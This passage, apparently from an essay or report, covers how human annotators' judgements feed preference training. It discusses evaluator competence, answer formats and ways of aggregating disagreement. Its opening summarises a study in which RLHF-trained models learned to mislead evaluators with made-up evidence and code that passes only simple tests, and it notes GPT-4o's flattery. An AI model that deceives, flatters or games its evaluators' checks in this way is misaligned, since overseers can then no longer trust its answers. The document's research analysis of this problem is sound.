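| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models became hardly any more accurate, but people approved of their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. With the task-specific reward, readers were wrong 58.5% of the time on a question with two options, which is worse than chance. The trained reading model produced more persuasive made-up evidence, including statistics, and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests that evaluators tended to write.

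Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenge these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). They reviewed the code and found what they consider major bugs. They argue that the bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit, and may account for much of the evidence. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no support for the original claim. They don't dispute the general point that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people.

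The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect, but it weakens the findings about the evaluators less. Regardless of how the models came to write as they did, people with money at stake accepted between 48% and 70% of the wrong answers.

OpenAI had a related problem with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, when training on users' thumbs-up ratings probably helped make the model flattering. Non-attitudes can't explain this, because a user who gives a thumbs-up to a reply that praises her business plan probably does like it. She would probably still like it next week, or if it were worded differently, so her preference would pass tests of consistency. But it shouldn't be treated as evidence that the reply was good, because she may not be able to judge that.

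### Who is competent to judge?

The studies above suggest that competence involves more than credentials, so hiring people who know more may not be enough. Hosking and colleagues put quotation marks around "expert" when they describe their own error labels, because their main advantage as annotators was the care they took. They admit that their labels weren't strictly unbiased either.

In Wen and colleagues' reading task, groups of three to five people with no time limit supplied the correct answers. The evaluators had three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. To finish it, they would have had to read about five times as fast as most adults. In practice they were judging an argument about a text they hadn't finished, and a degree in literature would not have helped them much.

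The programmers were better placed because they could run the code. At first they were also better at rejecting wrong answers, but after the model's training they accepted nearly half of its incorrect programs. The researchers had noticed in a pilot study that evaluators wrote two or three simple tests for each program, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. Expertise protects an evaluator less when the model has been trained to pass the checks that experts use. For the same reason, a nurse with three minutes to judge a long, confident reply about ibuprofen could miss a wrong dose if she always checks the warnings but seldom the arithmetic.

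People with experience of a subject may notice things that neither crowdworkers nor professionals do. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, describes a study by Patton and colleagues, who asked students and local community members to label tweets from vulnerable people in Chicago. The community members marked more tweets as aggressive, which Munir and colleagues attribute to a protective attitude towards their community. They also say that the students "underestimated" aggression. This would be true only if the community members' labels were more accurate, which a difference between the two sets of labels doesn't show.

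Two people can also label posts differently while knowing the same things. Suppose each of 100 posts has a 30% chance of being a real threat, and a student and a local resident both know this. The student flags a post only if it is more likely than not to be a threat, so he flags none and misses about 30 threats. The resident thinks a missed threat is much worse than a false alarm, so she flags any post with more than a 20% chance of being a threat. She flags all 100, catching every threat and raising about 70 false alarms. Her labels differ from his because of her view about which mistakes matter more, not because she knows more about the posts. The people who would suffer from a missed threat may have the best claim to decide that, which is a reason to give her authority.

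The resident may well also know more than the student. She might recognise a local nickname or a line from a song. A developer could check whether she does know more by comparing both people's labels with what later proved true, but would have to count missed threats and false alarms separately, because a single accuracy figure would mix her knowledge with her caution. In this example, the student is right about 70 posts and the resident about 30, although they know the same amount.

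Such a check isn't always possible. Whether a joke hurts people who stammer depends on their reactions, so no outside expert could show that they are wrong about it as a group. One person's reaction may be unusual, so the developer would need to ask several. People who stammer can also report what happened to them when they tried a treatment, but they would need trial results to know whether it works in general. A person is therefore competent on a particular question, which is how Craig described good informants.

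According to Munir and colleagues, projects usually select annotators by their past accuracy, speed and agreement with others. Speed and agreement can be misleading signs of a good annotator. A nurse annotating alongside people who know nothing about ibuprofen will be slower than they are if she looks up the tablets, and she will often be in the minority when she is right.

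## How much of what an annotator knows can the answer format carry?

Even a competent nurse with plenty of time can answer only in the format the developer gives her, and a choice between two replies can convey very little of what she knows. Information theory measures the amount conveyed in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A two-way choice carries at most one bit, and less if the annotator sometimes clicks the reply she would have rejected after more thought.

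Suppose that her considered view is equally likely to favour A or B, and that her click matches it with probability q. The click then carries this many bits about her view:

information = 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)

If q is 0.75, the result is 1 − 0.31 − 0.50, or about 0.19 bits. If q is 0.9, it is 0.53 bits. If giving annotators more time could raise the match from 75% to 90%, a developer would gain more per item that way than by doubling the number of annotators.

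Other formats can carry more. There are 24 ways to rank four replies, so a ranking of four can carry up to 4.6 bits. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs to train on but carries at most 18.5 bits, because many of the pairs follow from the others. A score out of 100 could in principle carry between six and seven bits, but a finer scale only helps people who can use it consistently. The PRISM participant who couldn't consistently score a greeting conveyed far less than that.

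### What two buttons leave out

When the nurse compares the two replies about ibuprofen, she might have any of these thoughts.

| What she thinks | What two buttons record | What would preserve it |
|---|---|---|
| A is far safer | A over B | A scale for strength of preference |
| I lean towards A but I'm not sure | A over B | A confidence rating |
| They are equally good | Whichever she clicks | A "tie" button |
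| A is better because it mentions the interaction | A over B | A written reason |
| Both are unsafe | Whichever she clicks | A "neither" button |
| It depends which tablets he takes | Whichever she clicks | A comment that someone reads |

Suppose an annotator comparing responses A and B is equally likely to think that A is better, that B is better, that they are equal, or that both are unsafe. Recording which of these she thinks would take two bits. If she can only click A or B, and she clicks the one she prefers when she has a preference and picks at random otherwise, her click carries half a bit of that information, even though she never makes a mistake.

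Extra answer options help only if training uses the answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) describe a loss that counts "no preference" as half a choice for each side, which pulls the two scores together. But they excluded every "can't tell" answer from their own data, so their participants look more certain than they were. "Both are unsafe" is harder to use, because the usual loss depends only on the gap between two scores and no comparison can lower both. The developer would need a separate rating for each reply.

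An annotator's reasons can show up across many choices. If the nurse keeps choosing replies with warnings, whether they are long or short, a reward model can learn that warnings matter to her and length doesn't. This explains how training can work at all on labels that carry so little information, but it depends on which pairs she sees. If the reply with a warning is always the longer one, more clicks won't separate the two reasons, though a written sentence from her might.

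### What the instructions let her say

The question annotators are asked also affects what their clicks can convey. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two kinds of annotation task. A *descriptive* task encourages annotators to give their own views, so the dataset serves as a detailed survey of individual beliefs. A *prescriptive* task asks them to apply one belief set out in the guidelines, so that a model can learn to apply it to new cases. Röttger and colleagues advise developers to aim for one kind and document their choice. Someone building a content moderation system would choose the prescriptive kind, according to *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023), because moderators have to enforce a single standard.

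In Coyne's terms, a prescriptive task uses annotators to extend the designers' judgement, and a descriptive task gathers evidence about what people think. Neither quite suits the nurse, because what she knows about ibuprofen would be irrelevant to a prescriptive task unless the guidelines mentioned it, and a descriptive task would record her warning as one person's belief, alongside the belief of the man who likes long answers.

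Balagopalan and colleagues found that workers identified fewer violations when asked about a rule than when asked about the features it forbade. This shows that a format can collect more answers and still lose what the developer wanted. Three yes-or-no answers about a meal can carry up to three bits, while a verdict on whether it breaks the school's rule carries at most one. But the three answers omit whether the worker thinks the rule should count against this particular meal, so a program that turns "high in sugar" straight into "violation" can't take that judgement into account.

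According to Neuroscience News' *AI Models Misjudge Rule Violations*, the researchers came across the difference while gathering data for another project, on how models can justify their predictions. They then showed that models trained on the factual labels gave significantly different verdicts from models trained on people's verdicts, and that the choice of label could affect performance more than dataset size did. This complicates Coyne's advice to divide annotation into separate qualities, since people's overall verdicts don't simply follow from the separate features.

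The information on the screen can also affect an annotator's choice. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked people which of two routes in a delivery game showed better behaviour, and showed some of them a number beside each route. They didn't tell anyone to use the number, but people's choices moved significantly towards it. If a developer displayed a reply's length, or an AI model's assessment of it, annotators might well follow that too, and the label would then partly record what the designers had displayed.

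### Choices meant as lessons

An annotator may click to report what she thinks, but she may also click to teach the model something. If she knows that her choices train a chatbot, she may pick the reply that sets a better example, even when she prefers the other one.

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, the psychologists Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) studied how people teach in this way. They imagine a dog called Fido, whose owner wants him to walk along a path to the house without stepping on the flowerbeds. She gives him a biscuit for each step towards the door. If Fido takes the biscuit as a sign that he did the right thing, he will soon reach the house. If he only wants biscuits, he will walk up and down the path for ever, because each step back lets him earn another biscuit for the step forward.

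In the first experiment, 39 people on Mechanical Turk each trained 24 virtual dogs. Each dog took one step, and the participant responded on a slider from a mild electric shock to a few treats. Thirty-six of the 39 gave feedback that created at least one loop a biscuit-seeking dog would exploit. This result rests on the participants' own views of dogs, because the researchers had asked them what mixtures of reward and punishment a dog would like. On average, a six-step loop through the garden and back to the start earned a dog more reward than punishment.

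In a later experiment, 180 people taught a virtual four-year-old to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet. They had more success with versions of the child that treated praise as a sign that they were doing the right thing than with versions that tried to collect as much praise as possible. They did worse as the child's algorithm got better at maximising reward. When the child repeated a loop of actions to collect more praise, people didn't cut back the praise that caused it.

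Preference training combines the two kinds of learning, because the reward model treats a choice as a sign and the language model is then trained to maximise the resulting score. Annotators compare whole replies, so Fido's loop doesn't arise in the same form, but a similar misunderstanding can. A nurse who prefers a reply with a warning may mean only that this case needed one, but the trained model may add warnings everywhere. InstructGPT's tendency to hedge on simple questions looks like a mild example.

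People also change their behaviour when they know an AI system will learn from it. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leaves both with nothing. People who knew their answers would train an AI system changed them to teach it the routines they wanted it to have. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, by the same researchers, reports that people would give up money to teach a system to be fair.

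These results support the view that annotators are often trying to communicate something. They also suggest that a click on A may also mean "the model should learn from A", which may differ from "I like A more". For example, an annotator might enjoy a joke about a groom's stammer and still choose the reply without it.

### Should developers read a choice literally?

A developer could try to account for people's efforts to teach when interpreting their choices. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines whether this is wise, using a robot that learns by watching a person. A literal person does what is best for her, while a pedagogic person does what will best show the robot her goals. The robot can treat the person as either kind.

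In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed too, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, while a teacher would walk on the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot then sees someone take the pavement. If it initially thought the grass was equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, and it assumes she is literal, it should now put the chance that the grass is allowed at one in three. If it assumes she is teaching, it concludes that the grass is forbidden. That conclusion is wrong if the grass is allowed and she just happened to take the pavement.

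Milli and Dragan prove that, whenever the person and the robot share the same goal, the four combinations rank as follows:

teacher, read as teaching ≥ teacher, read literally ≥ literal person, read literally ≥ literal person, read as teaching

The first inequality holds because a robot that expects teaching is by definition the best match for a teacher. The second holds because the teacher has adapted her behaviour to a literal robot, so she does at least as well with it as a literal person would. The last holds because a literal robot is the best match for a literal person. The developer therefore risks more by mistaking a literal person for a teacher than by making the opposite mistake.

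They then tested the idea on behaviour that an earlier study had recorded from 60 people, some of whom had a bonus for teaching. The robot had to work out which of eight sets of rules applied. Reading people literally worked slightly better even when they were trying to teach, although the difference wasn't significant. One reason is that some of the people who were meant to teach didn't. The model of a teacher described only 70% of them better than the model of a literal person did. This explains some of the gap between theory and data, but Milli and Dragan say it can't explain all of it.

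A more accurate model of teachers didn't solve the problem. Milli and Dragan give a small example in which one model makes the observed behaviour four times as likely as another does, yet is worse for inferring its causes. So a developer who chooses a model of annotators because it predicts their clicks well may still be wrong about what the annotators want.

This is a respectable argument for the standard formula, which treats each choice as a noisy report of hidden strengths and doesn't infer any further intent. If the nurse prefers the cautious reply, the developer shouldn't assume that she meant to condemn everything about the other one, including its friendly tone. But the proof requires the annotator and the developer to share a goal, and an annotator who wants to get through her quota doesn't fully share the developer's. It also compares only two ways of guessing what people mean from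 their behaviour, when the developer could also ask them.

### Training people to fit the formula

The ranking above also shows that a system that interprets people literally does best with someone who knows how it will interpret her. Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier for people to teach. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead try to change how people answer, so that their choices match the formula used to interpret them.

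Their participants watched pairs of short routes in the delivery game, where a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. One way to compare the routes is by *partial return*, the sum of the points along each route. Another is by *regret*, which measures how far the driver's decisions fell short of the best ones available. The two can conflict. Buying a lottery ticket that wins, for example, has a good outcome but was still a poor decision. A reward model built on the assumption that people judge by partial return will learn the wrong reward from people who judge by regret.

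The researchers tried displaying the relevant number, training people to calculate it, and changing the question. Instead of the neutral "Which path do you prefer?", they asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making".

| What the researchers changed | Intended standard | Did choices fit it better? | Did the learned rewards improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the number | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
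| | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people in the same game | Partial return | Yes | No |
| | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people, then switched games | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | No | Yes |
| Reworded the question | Partial return | Slightly | Yes |
| | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |

The results in the last column come from the researchers' reading of graphs, not from statistical tests. The groups were small, with about 40 people each when the researchers displayed the number and nine or ten in the other experiments. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game wore people out. In a further version with random tunnels, a question designed to make people judge by expected results moved them significantly towards regret instead. So wording can influence choices, but designers can't be sure in which direction.

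Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues stress that they aim to change how people express their values, not the values themselves. There is a good case for this, because annotators who know what the developer will infer from a click can use it to tell the developer more. But practice with an answer format won't help them report something the format has no option for.

Unlike developers on real projects, the researchers could also check whether the learned rewards were right, because they had taught the participants how many points everything was worth. Nobody has a list of points for what the nurse thinks a medical answer should contain. If training changed her choices, the developer couldn't easily tell whether she was expressing her judgement more clearly or had replaced it with the designers'. The researchers add that most chatbot training concerns single replies, where partial return and regret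 hardly differ. They expect their method to be more useful for tasks that take many steps.

### Reasons and new categories

A developer can also widen the format, most simply by asking for a rationale, the annotator's reason in her own words. *Activating the Annotator* found that such reasons reveal whether people are drawing on their own lives or on the literal wording of a text. But a reason written after the click may be a justification the annotator thought of afterwards. Writing also takes time, so a fixed budget buys fewer judgements, and writing favours people who express themselves easily, which clicking does not.

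Another option is to let annotators extend the list of labels. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Nuance*, compare subjective annotation with the qualitative analysis that social scientists apply to interviews and other texts, where researchers often revise their categories as they read. They make five recommendations for capturing more of what annotators notice, and demonstrate them on an RLHF case. If the labels for medical answers were "accurate", "clear" and "polite", the nurse could propose "fails to ask about other medicines". Someone, usually the researchers, would still have to decide whether that is a new category or a kind of inaccuracy, and whether to review the items already labelled.

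OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) tested a wider format on a large scale. About 1,000 people in 19 countries reviewed prompts on which reasonable people might want different answers, so that OpenAI could compare their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. For each prompt, participants ranked four replies, explained their ranking, rated some criteria for a good reply and wrote criteria of their own. They had to be able to read English but could give their reasons in their native language.

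An AI model ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. OpenAI warns that some of this agreement may have come from human preference data the model had already learned from, not from the Model Spec. Disagreement clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In the first, a reasoning model suggested changes based on people's rankings and reasons, and the process kept only those that improved agreement with the rankings. In the second, a researcher read the material and wrote proposals, and a reasoning model checked whether people's reasons supported them. For one conversation, the researcher noticed that people would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method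 missed this.

OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. They had some grounds for not always following the participants, who had judged one conversation at a time and had no reason to think about risks such as mass political manipulation. But OpenAI didn't ask them whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, which it lists among the project's limitations. So although the participants could change the designers' minds, which is the most revealing sign of an informant, they had no way to correct a misunderstanding of their views.

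Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, trained a model on principles drawn from public input. About 1,000 Americans voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own. The researchers removed some statements, merged others, turned those with broad support into a list of principles, and had an AI model apply the list during training. The resulting model showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and did about as well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. This suggests that public contributions can shape a model without making it less capable. It doesn't show that written principles convey more of what people know than clicks on a preferred response do, since both models learned from written principles.

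The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* describes a related OpenAI-funded trial with 500 people sampled to represent the US population. The aim was to find the "wisest" moral intuitions in the group and compile them into a "moral graph" that developers could use in training. A search for wisdom gives better contributions more influence than a poll would. That makes it closer to asking informants, but it also requires a defensible way to tell which contributions are wise.

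### Criteria that annotators write

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published the criteria from OpenAI's study of about 1,000 people and tested how well those criteria predict people's preferences. For each prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could then add and rate their own. On a question about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, for example, people asked for evidence from real trials, arguments on both sides and some history of the idea.

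Language models removed criteria that were unclear, contradictory, too subjective or mostly irrelevant, as well as entries such as "I like this". About 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts remained, and Hitzig and colleagues released these as the full version. They also made a core version, in which language models and human reviewers merged similar criteria and kept up to four compatible, highly rated ones for each prompt.

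The merging changes what people said. On a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, participants had asked the model to include relevant Islamic context, to leave out religious commentary, and to point out patriarchal power and drawbacks for women. The core version omits religion and patriarchy and contains only the instruction "Mention how polygyny affects gender equality." Some loss is unavoidable, since no reply could satisfy all the original requests. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the participants' dominant views and that quirks of the language models can affect what counts as unclear or redundant. They published the full version so that others can check the merging.

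To score a reply on the full version, they add up the criteria it meets and divide by the highest score possible. The weight of each criterion is:

weight = average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

They tested the scores on 140 of the prompts with 982 people, of whom 297 were new to the project. Each person ranked three replies to a prompt. A language model had rewritten one of the replies to meet more of the criteria and another to be more helpful in general. When two replies had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. The second figure is higher partly because averaging removes disagreements between individuals, which no single score could predict. The scores predicted people's choices better when they were further apart.

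So the criteria capture part of what people prefer but miss a good deal of it. They are easier to inspect than clicks, but a model can exploit either. Hitzig and colleagues used the scores to compare existing models and didn't train one on them. They warn that a model trained to maximise such a score might learn to write long replies that address each criterion superficially.

### The nurse's three answers

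Suppose the nurse looks at the ibuprofen replies again, and the developer lets her answer in three ways. She clicks "A over B". Her rationale is "A warns him that ibuprofen can raise his blood pressure, and B doesn't. But neither asks which tablets he takes, and that matters." She also proposes the criterion "Ask which blood pressure tablets the user takes" and rates it 10.

The click records only a preference for A. In the rationale, the nurse explains the choice and also identifies a fault in both replies. A researcher who read it could fix the question, write a better reply or draft a general rule about asking for other medicines, but it may also go unread. The criterion doesn't distinguish A from B, since neither meets it, but it can be applied to replies that the nurse has never seen.

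Suppose the developer scores replies as Hitzig and colleagues do, with each criterion weighted by its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Sixteen people have rated "Warn that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure" at an average of 6 and "Sound reassuring" at an average of 3, so these criteria have weights of 12 and 6. Only the nurse has rated her own criterion, at 10, so its weight is 10. A third reply, C, gives the warning and asks about the tablets.

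| Reply | Criteria it meets | Score with the nurse's criterion | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Warning | 12/28 = 0.43 | 12/18 = 0.67 |
| B | Reassurance | 6/28 = 0.21 | 6/18 = 0.33 |
| C | Warning and question | 22/28 = 0.79 | 12/18 = 0.67 |

With her criterion, C is clearly the best reply. Without it, C ties with A, and her knowledge has no effect.

If the man who likes long answers writes "Use at least 300 words" and rates it 10, the same arithmetic gives him a weight of 10. But his reason is now visible, so a developer can remove it and see whether the ranking changes. When he only clicked, nobody could separate his liking for length from the nurse's judgement.

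Participants in OpenAI's study didn't see each other's criteria, so the other 16 people in the example would never have read the nurse's suggestion, though reading it might have been enough for them to agree that the tablets matter. Her criterion would have gone forward with only her own rating to language models that decided whether it was clear and relevant enough to keep.

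## What happens to the judgements of annotators who disagree?

Suppose three annotators compare the ibuprofen replies. The nurse chooses the cautious one, and her two colleagues choose the cheerful one. The developer has to turn these three choices into one training signal, and any rule for doing so relies on an assumption about why the nurse disagreed. She may have made a mistake, she may know something her colleagues don't, or she may want something different from a chatbot than they do.

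### Outvoting the dissenter

Under majority vote, the cheerful reply wins and the nurse's click disappears. Condorcet's jury theorem gives the best argument for this, provided that one answer is correct and the voters are independent and more often right than wrong. If three voters are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

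By the same figures, the three annotators will split on about 630 of 1,000 such items, and the lone dissenter will be right on 189 of those. The majority will be wrong on 216 items in total, so in seven out of eight of its mistakes, one annotator gave the right answer. A developer who records each split as just "A" or "B" can't look for those cases later.

*Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) describes a fundamental tension between the jury theorem's two conditions, competence and independence. Annotators who train on the same examples and consult the same reference books become more competent, but they also tend to make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, if three people all copy a website that is right 70% of the time, their shared answer is also right 70% of the time, and their agreement is no further evidence that it is correct.

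Annotators also differ in competence. Suppose the nurse is right about medicines 90% of the time and each of her colleagues 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority of the three will be right 79% of the time, so the developer would do better to ask only the nurse.

If annotators are reporting what they like, a dissenter hasn't missed a correct answer, so majority vote can't be defended as a way to correct mistakes. It could instead be defended as giving everyone an equal say. That defence works when a representative group has the authority to decide, but a pollster wants to know how many people disagree. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) cite evidence that discarding minority ratings moves the estimated average further from the population's true average. They also cite a finding that aggregated labels match white annotators'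 judgements disproportionately often.

### Weighting annotators by their record

A developer who wants correct answers can give some annotators more weight than others. According to Dietrich, the best rule for independent votes on a two-way question weights each person by a log-likelihood ratio. For someone who is equally accurate whichever answer is correct, with probability p of being right, this is:

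weight = log [ p / (1 − p) ]

An annotator with 90% accuracy gets a weight of 2.20 and one with 60% accuracy gets 0.41, so the nurse's vote counts about 5.4 times as much as a colleague's. Six such colleagues would have to agree with one another to outweigh her.

The difficulty is that the developer seldom knows how accurate anyone is, because he would need the correct answers to find out. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, addressed this problem for medical records, where nobody may know a patient's true response. Their method estimates the answers and the error rates together:

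1. Guess the true label of every item, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each annotator's answers with those guesses to estimate her error rates.
3. Estimate the labels again, giving more weight to annotators who now look accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

*DawidSkene*, software documentation from the crowdsourcing company Toloka, describes the same alternation. The software keeps a table for each worker of how often she gives each answer for each true label.

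This method can preserve a dissenter's correct judgement that a majority vote would discard. With accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60% and independent errors, the nurse will agree with each colleague on 58% of items, while the colleagues will agree with each other on only 52%. Over many items, the method uses this pattern to identify her as the most accurate of the three, without needing any correct answers.

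It can also do the opposite if her colleagues share a misconception. Suppose the three judge 100 pairs, 40 of them about medicines. The nurse gets all 100 right, while her colleagues both get the 40 about medicines wrong and the other 60 right. The majority vote matches the colleagues' judgements on those 40, so in step 2 the nurse appears to be 60% accurate and each colleague 100% accurate, the reverse of their true accuracies. Step 3 then gives the colleagues even more influence, the labels don't change, and the loop stops.

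The error arises because the method treats the two colleagues as independent witnesses. If they were independent, they would be extremely unlikely to make the same 40 mistakes, and a careless nurse would be a much better explanation of the disagreement. If almost all the questions in the batch had been about medicines, the nurse might have matched the majority only 10% of the time. Her weight would then have been −2.20, and her choice of A would have counted as evidence for B.

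A developer can reduce this risk by estimating annotators' accuracy separately for each subject and checking some medical items with a pharmacist. The method would still be unsuitable for questions of taste, because it would treat unusual preferences as errors.

### Pooling every click

A developer can train the reward model on every annotator's judgement, without identifying the annotators, instead of reducing the judgements to one label per item. This seems more generous to dissenters because every judgement affects the scores. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators prefer reply A, and the other 30 choose reply B because they find A harmful. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the best-fitting score gap is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, which correctly predicts that 30% of people will choose B.

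The dissent can disappear at the next stage, when the language model learns to maximise the score. A scores higher, so a fully optimised model always gives A unless there is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a penalty of strength β, the optimal model multiplies the starting odds of giving A by exp(0.85/β). If those odds were even, the model gives A 70% of the time when β is 1, but the odds rise to about 4,800 to one when β is 0.1. The 30 objectors' influence on the model therefore depends on β, which developers use for a different purpose.

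The pooled score also omits what the 30 had in common. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such information *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects annotators' choices but isn't an input to the reward model. It includes who the annotator is, which instructions she followed and whether she was tired. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises American students on college admissions, and its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

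Suppose that reading about the grant takes one point of benefit from each of 80 richer students and gives 50 points to each of 20 poorer students. The students gain 920 points in total, but 80% of the clicks are against the information. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only comparisons like these can always recover the ranking by average benefit, even with unlimited data. The ranking learned from comparisons matches the ranking by average benefit when hidden context acts like ordinary random noise that affects every reply in the same way. The researchers don't recommend just giving more weight to strong feelings, because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

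They also prove that if the developer samples pairs evenly and has enough data, pooled training instead produces a reward model that ranks replies by *Borda count*. This voting rule scores each option by how often, on average, people prefer it to the others. Suppose a user asks for a best man's speech, and the three possible replies are one with a joke about the groom's stammer, one with a milder joke and one with no joke. Sixty annotators rank them in that order. The other 40 rank the milder joke first and the stammer joke last.

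| Reply | Preferred to stammer joke | Preferred to mild joke | Preferred to no joke | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stammer joke | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Mild joke | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| No joke | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The mild joke gets the highest score, although 60% of annotators prefer the stammer joke to either alternative. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of the overlap between machine learning and voting theory, treats this as a known failure of the Borda rule, which can fail to choose an option that beats every other option head to head. The other 40% might call the mild joke's win a reasonable compromise, but it depends on the developer having included the reply with no joke. If annotators had compared only the two jokes, the stammer joke would have won by 60 to 40.

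Borda counting also gives annotators a reason to misreport their views. If the 60 had pretended to prefer no joke to the mild joke, the averages would have been 60% for the stammer joke, 50% for no joke and 40% for the mild joke, and the 60 would have got their first choice. This requires a good idea of how others will vote, which paid annotators who see a few scattered items rarely have. Organised users rating a public chatbot might find this easier to do.

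The analogy with voting has limits. The same survey reports Dai and Fleisig's objection that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce a vast range of related replies, and it changes as developers collect more data. The 40 objectors' clicks about the stammer joke may also affect jokes that nobody has voted on.

### Why do annotators disagree?

Whether these rules lose anything valuable depends on why annotators disagree. If they disagree mainly because of stable differences in knowledge or values, the same people should still disagree about the same items when the developer changes the format of the question.

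In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this with 720 pairs of replies from Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. They recruited 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course. For each pair, the same two annotators rated the replies one at a time from 1 to 5 and, on a separate occasion, chose the better one and said how much better it was. Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined.

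Ratings and comparisons produced similar levels of agreement. The annotators agreed on the better reply 54% of the time when the researchers inferred the preference from ratings, and 59% when they asked for it directly. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons, counting both the choice and the strength of preference. The researchers found no evidence for the common belief that comparisons give better data than ratings.

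But people disagreed about different items in the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two annotators' answers were at least three points apart. The overlap between the ambiguous items in the two formats was only 0.25, where 1 would mean that they were the same items. Unrelated sets of this size would overlap by about 0.11 to 0.15, depending on how one matches single replies to pairs. The researchers conclude that disagreement depends more on the format than on the items.

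Individual annotators expressed the same preference when rating replies as when comparing them only 60% of the time. This makes it hard to treat every disagreement as a difference in perspective, since a nurse who thinks a reply is dangerous should think so in both formats. The format may have changed what annotators were judging, or they may have made many slips. These explanations are hard to distinguish here because each item had two annotators, so one careless answer is enough to make an item look ambiguous. The vague instructions probably added to the disagreement.

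When the researchers removed the ambiguous items, kappa rose to at least 0.70, and they concluded that a developer could get a high-quality dataset by discarding 10–12% of the items. But removing the largest disagreements raises any measure of agreement, whether the removed answers were mistakes or expert objections.

Other studies have found disagreements with identifiable causes. Fleisig and colleagues describe Venezuelan workers who seemed to mislabel images because some English words and their Spanish translations cover slightly different sets of objects. In another project, annotators differed over whether a picture of a bird counts as a "bird". Demographics explain only part of the variation. In a hate speech study that Fleisig and colleagues cite, race helped predict disagreement, but gender and education didn't. People's use of social media and their views on whether toxic content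 is a problem helped a great deal.

They also point out that researchers use "bias" in two senses. An annotator is statistically biased if her answers fall far from the average, and socially biased if she is prejudiced against a group. If a comment attacks her own group and she recognises an insult the others miss, her answer will be far from the average, but the average may reflect prejudice. A developer who removes "biased" annotators without separating these senses may remove her.

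### Which disagreements are worth keeping?

Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, call the unjustified suppression of relevant disagreement during AI development *perspectival homogenization*. They argue that disagreement matters both because it's fair to include people and because it helps people find out the truth, even on questions with objective answers, such as how to label clinical data. Many researchers, by contrast, think it matters only for subjective questions, and mainly for fairness.

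They give four reasons. People with different backgrounds bring different knowledge and ways of solving a problem, so they are less likely to make the same mistake. Some members of marginalised groups have learned to recognise harms that others overlook. Disagreement makes people give reasons and look for evidence, and groups whose members disagree do better on some logic puzzles. Finally, disagreement among well-informed people is evidence that everyone should be less confident, and a developer who deletes a six-to-four split loses that evidence.

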